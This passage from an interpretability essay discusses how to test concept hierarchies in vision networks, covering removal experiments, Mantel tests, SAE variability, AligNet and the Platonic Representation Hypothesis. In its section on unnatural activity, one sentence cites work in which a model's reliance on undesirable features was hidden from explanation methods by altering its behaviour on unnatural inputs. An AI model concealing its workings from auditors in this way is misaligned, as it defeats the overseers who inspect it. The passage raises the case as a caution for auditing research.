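Such a link shows that the later activity is sensitive to the earlier direction. Two detectors in separate networks would have no such link, however often they were active together. But as with TCAV, only the sign of the effect counts, so the link doesn't show how much the earlier concept normally contributes. It also doesn't show that the vector represents wheels rather than something that accompanies them. The link isn't a relation between general and specific categories either, since a wheel is part of a tow truck and asphalt is the surface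 tow trucks drive on.

Kowal and colleagues tested the links by averaging their strengths along all the paths from a concept to the class. Concepts with stronger paths tended to come from regions that gave the class a higher score when shown alone. This correlation supports the links as a group but doesn't test any individual link. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) test their links by inserting and deleting the earlier concepts, starting with those that seem most influential, and measuring how the later ones change. The most accurate method they tried for calculating influence was Integrated Gradients, which adds up the effects of many small steps between a baseline and the actual activity.

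Kowal and colleagues tested the concepts themselves by intervention. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they subtracted one concept in each of four layers and measured accuracy on that class. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. However, a concept's centre is an average of real activity, so it includes whatever all pictures have in common. Subtracting it weakens the layer's activity in general, which subtracting a random direction hardly does. Subtracting concepts that belong to other classes would be a stricter comparison.

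### Removing the parent

A similar experiment can test a hierarchy. If a network uses "animal" to recognise beagles and tabby cats, removing the direction for "animal" should do more harm to them than to lorries and hammers. The size of the effect is

$$D = \text{average loss on the children} - \text{average loss on unrelated concepts}$$

where the loss is the fall in accuracy. Subtracting the second term allows for general damage to the network. The children and the unrelated concepts should start with similar accuracy, because a class that the network barely recognises is easier to disrupt.

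The researcher should first compare removing the "animal" direction with subtracting a random vector as long as the part removed. Removing a random direction instead would change the activity too little for a fair comparison. In a layer with 2,000 units, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with a picture's activity, so removing it would change the activity by only about 2% of its length, while removing "animal" might change it by 30%.

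A large value of $D$ can still arise without a separate feature for animals. Suppose a network represents four animals by directions $d_1$ to $d_4$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the rest. A probe for "animal" may find their average direction, $v = (d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4)/2$. Removing it from the activity for a beagle gives

$$d_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}v = 0.75\,d_1 - 0.25\,(d_2 + d_3 + d_4)$$

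The beagle has lost a quarter of its strength, and a lorry at right angles to all four has lost nothing. But the average of a beagle, a lorry, a teapot and a hammer would do just as much harm to its own members. The second comparison is therefore with false parents, made by fitting the same kind of probe to random groups of classes. Invented results might look like this, in percentage points:

| Direction removed | Loss on its children | Loss on other concepts | $D$ |
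|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| Random directions of equal size | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| False parents | 24 | 9 | 15 |

For the random directions, the "children" are the animals. The false parents show that 15 of the 22 points could come from averaging any group of classes, which leaves 7 for something that animals in particular share. With only the random directions for comparison, the result would look decisive. The significance of the 7 points depends on how widely the results vary across false parents.

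The kind of mistake the network makes also helps identify what the removed direction carried. A network that has lost the distinction between animals and other things should start to confuse beagles with lorries. If it calls beagles poodles instead, the direction probably carried details about breeds.

### Unnatural activity and backup routes

Every removal experiment risks putting the network into a state that no picture would produce. In the two-unit layer at the start of this section, removing the direction for "red" changes the activity from (4, 3) to (1.12, −0.84). If the units normally turn negative numbers into zero, the later layers have never received a negative number, and their response may reveal little about how they handle pictures that aren't red. Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests partly for this reason, and also because zero doesn't necessarily mean "absent". They cite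 a case of particular concern to auditors, in which researchers hid a model's dependence on undesirable features from standard explanation methods by changing its behaviour on unnatural inputs.

A researcher can reduce the risk of creating unusual activity in the network by setting the reading along the concept's direction to a value taken from a real picture without the concept, instead of removing the direction completely. The resulting combination may still be unusual, so it helps to check how far it lies from the activity of real pictures. Small changes are safer than large ones, and an effect that grows steadily with the size of the change is less likely to come from a sudden breakdown at the largest changes. Changing the picture has a similar problem, since shuffled captions can specify unlikely scenes, such as an oven in a bedroom.

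Backup routes cause the opposite error, making a concept seem unused when the network depends on it. Suppose two units both measure redness, and the score for "fire engine" is the larger of their two activities. If a red picture gives both units an activity of 1, the score is 1. Switching off either unit alone leaves the score at 1, but switching off both reduces it to 0. A researcher who tested the units one at a time would conclude that the network doesn't use colour.

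A new probe, fitted after the removal, can show whether the concept is still readable elsewhere in the network, which the old probe can't do because it reads only the removed direction. Removing further directions until no probe succeeds would eliminate the remaining copies of the concept, but Lovering and Pavlick's experience suggests that this may damage other concepts first. Changing the picture affects all the copies at once. If a white fire engine gets a much lower score than an otherwise identical red one, the network uses colour, even if removing the direction for "red" makes no difference. If removing that direction lowers the score but repainting the fire engine doesn't, the direction probably stands for something other than red.

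## What changes a hierarchy: the network, the objective or the data?

A network's hierarchy depends on its architecture, its training images, the random seed and the training objective. The objective is what training tries to improve, such as the share of correct labels or the match between pictures and captions. Separating the effects of these four factors requires comparing several networks.

### One set of probe images, many networks

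In a crossed design, a researcher trains a network for every combination of factors. Three architectures, three objectives, three training sets and five seeds make 135 networks. The researcher runs them all on the same probe dataset and measures every hierarchy in the same way. Comparing two networks that differ in one factor shows its effect. Comparing the full set also shows whether factors interact, for example whether the training set matters more for one objective than for another.

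The shared probe images alone can't explain a difference between two hierarchies, but they might explain why all 135 are the same. A difference can therefore be better evidence than a match that the measurement reflects the networks, provided the difference is larger than that between seeds.

Few people can afford to train 135 networks, so most studies compare existing ones, in which the architecture, objective and data tend to vary together. Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared 64 vision models in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024). Only the models trained to match images with text had used the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, had learned from labels. A difference between the image-text models and the ImageNet-21k models could therefore come from the objective or from the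 data.

No experiment can fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because labels and captions are part of the data and also define the objective. But an experiment can keep the images the same and change what the network has to predict from them.

### Comparing two hierarchies

To compare two networks' hierarchies, a researcher can turn each into a matrix of distances between concepts. The distance may be the gap between a network's average activity for two concepts or, in a tree, the height at which their branches join. Twenty concepts give 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 distances. The researcher then correlates one network's distances with the other's, usually by rank, so that differences in scale don't affect the result.

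An ordinary significance test would treat the 190 distances as independent, but each concept contributes to 19 of them. The Mantel test avoids this mistake by permuting the concept names. It reorders the rows and columns of one matrix together, so that "dog" might take over all the distances of "lorry", and recalculates the correlation. After many shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the real one}}{1 + \text{all shuffles}}$$

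If 4 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real correlation, p is 0.005.

This test can't give a significant result for small hierarchies. If two networks both group dogs with cats and cars with lorries, and all other pairs are equally far apart, the correlation is 1. But 8 of the 24 possible orders of the names leave the groups unchanged, so p can't fall below about 1/3. With two groups of four concepts, 1,152 of the 40,320 orders leave the groups unchanged, so p can be as low as 0.03.

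A significant result may also reflect only a shared split between animals and artefacts. To test for finer agreement, the researcher can shuffle names within each group separately.

### An invented example

Suppose that a crossed design gives these average correlations between hierarchies:

| What differs between the two networks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Random seed only | 0.92 |
| Architecture, with the same training set | 0.85 |
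| Training set, with the same architecture | 0.40 |

The first row shows the highest correlation that can be expected, because even networks that differ only by chance don't agree perfectly. In this experiment, the hierarchy depends far more on the training set than on the architecture. Changing the training set lowers the correlation by 0.52, compared with 0.07 for changing the architecture.

That conclusion applies only to the changes the researcher made. A study that compared three similar convolutional networks but replaced everyday photographs with satellite images would change the data far more than the architecture. Other choices could reverse which factor appears to matter more.

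The probe images might explain some of the remaining 0.40. Suppose that distances computed from raw pixels correlate at 0.5 with each network's distances. The partial correlation between networks with different training sets is then

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.5 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.5^2} = 0.20$$

so half of their agreement disappears. The same correction only reduces the 0.85 to 0.80. The networks that share a training set have something in common that pixels don't explain, and they probably acquired it from that training set.

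The 0.85 doesn't mean that the networks failed to learn the hierarchy, only that it doesn't distinguish one of these architectures from another.

### Does the network vary, or the autoencoder?

If the hierarchy comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), it may also vary with the SAE's own random seed, even when the network stays the same. A researcher who fits one SAE to each network can't tell this variation from a difference between the networks.

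The solution is to fit several SAEs to each network. Suppose that hierarchies from two SAEs on the same network correlate at 0.60, and hierarchies from SAEs on two different networks correlate at 0.55. If the SAEs' random variation is independent, a standard correction for unreliable measurements estimates the agreement between the networks themselves:

$$\frac{0.55}{\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.60}} \approx 0.92$$

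The networks are nearly the same, and most of the disagreement comes from the SAEs. Distances between the average activity for each concept avoid this problem because they don't require an SAE.

Grandien and colleagues found that the size of the graph hardly changed from one SAE seed to another. For their deepest hierarchy on CLIP, the standard deviation was 19 for the number of features and 81 for the number of links, which averaged 6,170. They conclude that the learned structures are not sensitive to the training process, but two graphs can each have 6,170 links and share few of them. A stronger test would match features between SAEs by their activity on the same images and count the links that recur.

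Comparing the SAE types gave similar results on CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma, so Grandien and colleagues think the difficulties in learning a good hierarchy come mainly from how SAEs are trained. Individual links could still depend on the network, and one of their examples suggests that some do.

### Swimming pools and billiard tables

In one CLIP hierarchy, Grandien and colleagues found a general feature for "pool" whose children were swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Swimming and billiards have little in common except the English word "pool", and CLIP learned by matching pictures with captions. Grandien and colleagues therefore attribute the group to CLIP's training on language.

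The shared word "pool" is a plausible explanation for why CLIP groups swimming pools with billiard tables, but both are also brightly coloured rectangles with a raised edge. It would help to look for the same group in DINOv2, which learned without captions, although it also learned from different pictures. A cleaner test would train two copies of CLIP on the same pictures, one with English captions and one with French. French uses *piscine* for the swimming pool and *billard* for the game, so the group should weaken or disappear in the French version if the word caused it.

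### Training on eight classes instead of a thousand

In a cleaner experiment, Mehta and Bonner (2026, *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*) trained networks from scratch on the same ImageNet photographs, with the same architecture and training settings, and varied only the labels.

To make broad classes without human labels, the researchers ran the photographs through an existing network and found the direction along which its activity varied most. Splitting the photographs at the median along that direction gave two classes. Splitting them again along a second direction gave four, and a third gave eight. The researchers made up to 64 classes this way and compared training on them with ordinary training on 1,000 classes.

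They then compared each network's distances between 1,854 kinds of object with distances derived from 4.7 million human judgements, in which people looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched the human distances more closely than networks trained on 1,000. The eight-class network was the closer match for 82% of the objects. The pattern held for a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, so it doesn't depend on a single architecture.

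The eight-class network clearly separated animals, food and vehicles, while the 1,000-class network arranged them more diffusely, probably because training on 1,000 classes rewards separating beagles from poodles as much as beagles from lorries. Someone who measured only the second network might conclude that a network doesn't learn broad categories from ImageNet photographs, when the labels were partly responsible for the diffuse arrangement.

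The broad classes could have passed on a hierarchy from the network used to create them, which in some experiments was CLIP. Mehta and Bonner therefore also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these still matched human judgements better than the 1,000-class network did, though less well than one trained on CLIP's classes. But the distinctions were chosen because they are known to matter in human vision, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would learn them from photographs alone.

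The choice of broad classes matters. When Mehta and Bonner based the classes on raw pixels, the trained networks matched recordings from higher visual areas of the brain less well than an untrained network did.

### Teaching a network the human hierarchy

Researchers at Google DeepMind changed the hierarchy of networks that had already been trained. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, call their method AligNet. As Lampinen and Greff describe it in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025), it has three steps:

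1. Take a pretrained vision model and train a small addition to it on human odd-one-out choices. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher make millions of such choices about ImageNet photographs.
3. Train other vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's choices.

The human choices covered only a few thousand pictures, so large models trained directly on those choices would have memorised them. The teacher made it possible to use many more pictures.

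Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students against new human choices collected at several levels of the hierarchy. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, an ordinary classifier matched the majority human choice 36.1% of the time, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. AligNet training raised this to 65.7%, and raised DINOv2's rate from 57.4% to 68.6%. People matched one another 61.9% of the time, and a model can exceed that figure because the majority choice is less variable than one person's.

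The distances between pictures inside the classifier changed according to human categories. Pictures of the same kind of thing tended to move closer together, and pictures from different broad categories tended to move apart. For example, pictures of lizards had been close to those of some plants and fruit because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but moved towards those of other animals.

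The classifier's score of 36% on the odd-one-out task is compatible with the finding that ImageNet classifiers mostly confuse animals with other animals, because the two measurements cover different relations between classes. A classifier's mistakes depend on which other classes score highest for a given picture. Choosing the odd one out among a lizard, a dog and a melon depends on distances between classes that the classifier may never confuse.

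AligNet shows that a training signal can reorganise a network's hierarchy. Muttenthaler and colleagues explain that the method supplies the structure of human categories through both the teacher's choices and the selection of pictures. They used clusters of the teacher's activity to select triplets in which two pictures were usually more closely related than the third. So although the students weren't explicitly supervised to follow human category levels, as Lampinen and Greff write, AligNet doesn't show that networks discover the human hierarchy in photographs.

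Models with different original objectives also became much more alike after AligNet training. This is to be expected, since they all had the same teacher, so it isn't evidence that they would have converged without it.

### Which networks resemble each other?

Ciernik and colleagues compared many existing models, two at a time, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is high if two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. Models with the same type of objective tended to form groups, but there were no obvious groups by architecture or size. Training data seemed to matter less than the objective, but nearly all the models had learned from large, varied collections. In a separate analysis, training on less varied data had a noticeable effect.

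They repeated the comparison on 23 probe datasets, including medical images and photographs of flowers. For each pair of datasets, they correlated the similarities between models on one with the similarities between the same models on the other. The average correlation was 0.76, so models that resembled each other on one dataset usually did on another. The results were most consistent for models trained without labels or text. A crossed design with a single probe dataset may therefore give an answer that holds only for that kind of picture, so it is worth repeating with a second dataset.

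These comparisons concern how networks arrange individual images, not how they arrange concepts into a hierarchy. Two networks could arrange the images of each dog breed differently and still place all the breeds under "dog".

### Learning the same images first

Other evidence suggests that networks have much in common whatever their design. Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, recorded which training images each of several networks classified correctly after every epoch. Their agreement score is

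$$\frac{\text{images that every network gets right}}{\text{images that at least one network gets right}}$$

Suppose two networks each get 60 of 100 images right. At least 20 of those images must be the same, so the lowest possible score is 20/100, or 20%. If their successes were independent, both would get about 36 images right and both would miss about 16, for a score of 36/84, or 43%. If they got exactly the same images right, the score would be 100%.

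On CIFAR-10, agreement was well above the minimum, particularly early in training, and four very different architectures agreed about as much as copies of a single architecture. Networks trained on random labels also agreed, although the agreement grew more slowly, so the meaning of the labels can't be the whole explanation. An earlier study by Hacohen and colleagues had found no agreement with random labels. Pliushch and colleagues report that agreement correlates with simple image statistics, such as the strength of edges and the number of distinct regions.

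Several networks may all learn a category early because its pictures are simple. Networks can also learn the same images first and still represent them differently, as Pliushch and colleagues note, so a shared learning order is only indirect evidence of a shared hierarchy.

### Shared and unique concepts

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) split each layer's activity into independent directions and tested how well the activity of other networks could predict each one. A direction that every other network could predict scored close to 1, and one unique to its network scored close to 0.

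The comparison covered 20 networks that differed only in their seed, 19 with different architectures, and nine with different training tasks. In all three sets, most directions were largely unique to one network, while nearly all the networks shared a small group of directions. The shared directions were also the easiest to predict from brain scans of people looking at the same photographs.

The number of unique directions overstates how different the networks are, because a direction that explains little of a layer's activity counts as much as one that explains a lot. Chen and Bonner expected the shared directions to be among those that explain a lot. Untrained networks also shared some directions, because natural images have regularities that survive random filters. But these directions matched the brain scans much less well than those shared by trained networks, so training changes what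 networks have in common.

Named concepts give a more specific comparison. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) extracted ten concepts per class from one network and used a second network's activity to predict how strong each concept was in different image patches. Across four pairs of networks, the correlation between predicted and actual strength was above 0.6 for most concepts.

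A few exceptions affected a network's predictions. For the class "barbell", a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting weights. A small vision transformer's prediction responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people, which suggests that the transformer lacked this concept.

An overall correlation can easily hide such a difference. If two networks agree on 49 concepts and place one differently, at most 49 of the 1,225 distances change, or 4%. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025), by the same three researchers, describes a method for finding the differences directly. For each image, the method ranks all the others by distance in both networks, then searches for groups that are close together in one network but not in the other. A change from nearest neighbour to 101st counts far more than a change from 500th to 600th. The method could reveal a branch that only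 one network has if it were applied to concepts instead of images.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a much stronger claim about agreement, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between vision and language models, because they are all approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

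Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that some of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the networks. CKA can give a positive score to two unrelated networks, and this chance score rises with the number of units per layer. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so a high score by chance is more likely.

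To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the images in one network, much as the Mantel test shuffles concept names, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. If $s$ is the real score and $\tau$ is a high score among the shuffles, such as the 95th percentile, the corrected score is

$$\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. Suppose a small pair of networks scores 0.50 with a $\tau$ of 0.20, and a large pair scores 0.62 with a $\tau$ of 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.37, so the larger networks are no more alike.

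Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. A second measure counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are neighbours, but find little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement.

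For a hierarchy, this would mean that as networks improve, they agree more about the smallest groups of concepts but not necessarily about the largest ones. The study is only a rough guide here, because it compared vision models with language models, using images and captions, rather than two vision models on a set of concepts.

Whether representations converge in their overall arrangement isn't settled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend, so such convergence remains possible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. Ciernik and colleagues found that the answer also depends on the probe images. On ImageNet, many pairs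 of accurate models had quite different representations, while on single-subject collections, such as flowers, accurate models had similar ones.

High similarity between models isn't always a result of learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, so training made those models less alike.

### Does the world supply the hierarchy?

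John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, developed in work on AI alignment, gives a reason to expect different learners to agree. Most details of an object have little effect on anything far from it. Knowing the position of each hair on a dog barely helps to predict the rest of a scene, but knowing that it is a dog helps to predict how it will move and what it will chase. According to the hypothesis, a short summary of an object captures most of what affects distant things, and many kinds of learner, including people, will arrive at the same summaries.

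If this is right, a hierarchy can belong to both the data and the network. Dogs resemble other animals in the world and therefore in photographs, and every competent network trained on those photographs learns the resemblance.

Chen and Bonner's shared directions support this view because they appear in networks with different architectures and tasks and resemble activity in the human brain. Mehta and Bonner's eight-class networks also support it because they agreed with human judgements that they had never been trained on.

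But most of these networks learned from ImageNet or similar collections. People chose what to photograph, usually centered it, and often photographed it in a typical place. If two networks both group cows with grass, their agreement reflects where farmers keep cows or photographers take pictures of them as much as it reflects cows themselves. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues against inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, because networks may share spurious correlations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that even researchers who accept that representations converge have no consensus about what they converge to.

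AligNet's results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. If "animal" is a natural summary, it is odd that capable vision models needed human judgements to place lizards with other animals instead of with plants. A defender could reply that much of what animals have in common, such as moving, eating and breeding, is invisible in a still photograph. A network trained only on photographs would then have no basis for learning the category, while one trained on video might. If this reply is right, the results don't count against the hypothesis, but agreement between image classifiers is a poor test of it.

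A better test would use training sets that show the same things but were made in different ways, such as holiday photographs, pictures from automatic wildlife cameras and museum photographs of specimens. If the hypothesis is right, networks trained on each set should still place dogs near other mammals when run on the same probe images, but a link between cows and grass should disappear in the network trained on museum photographs.
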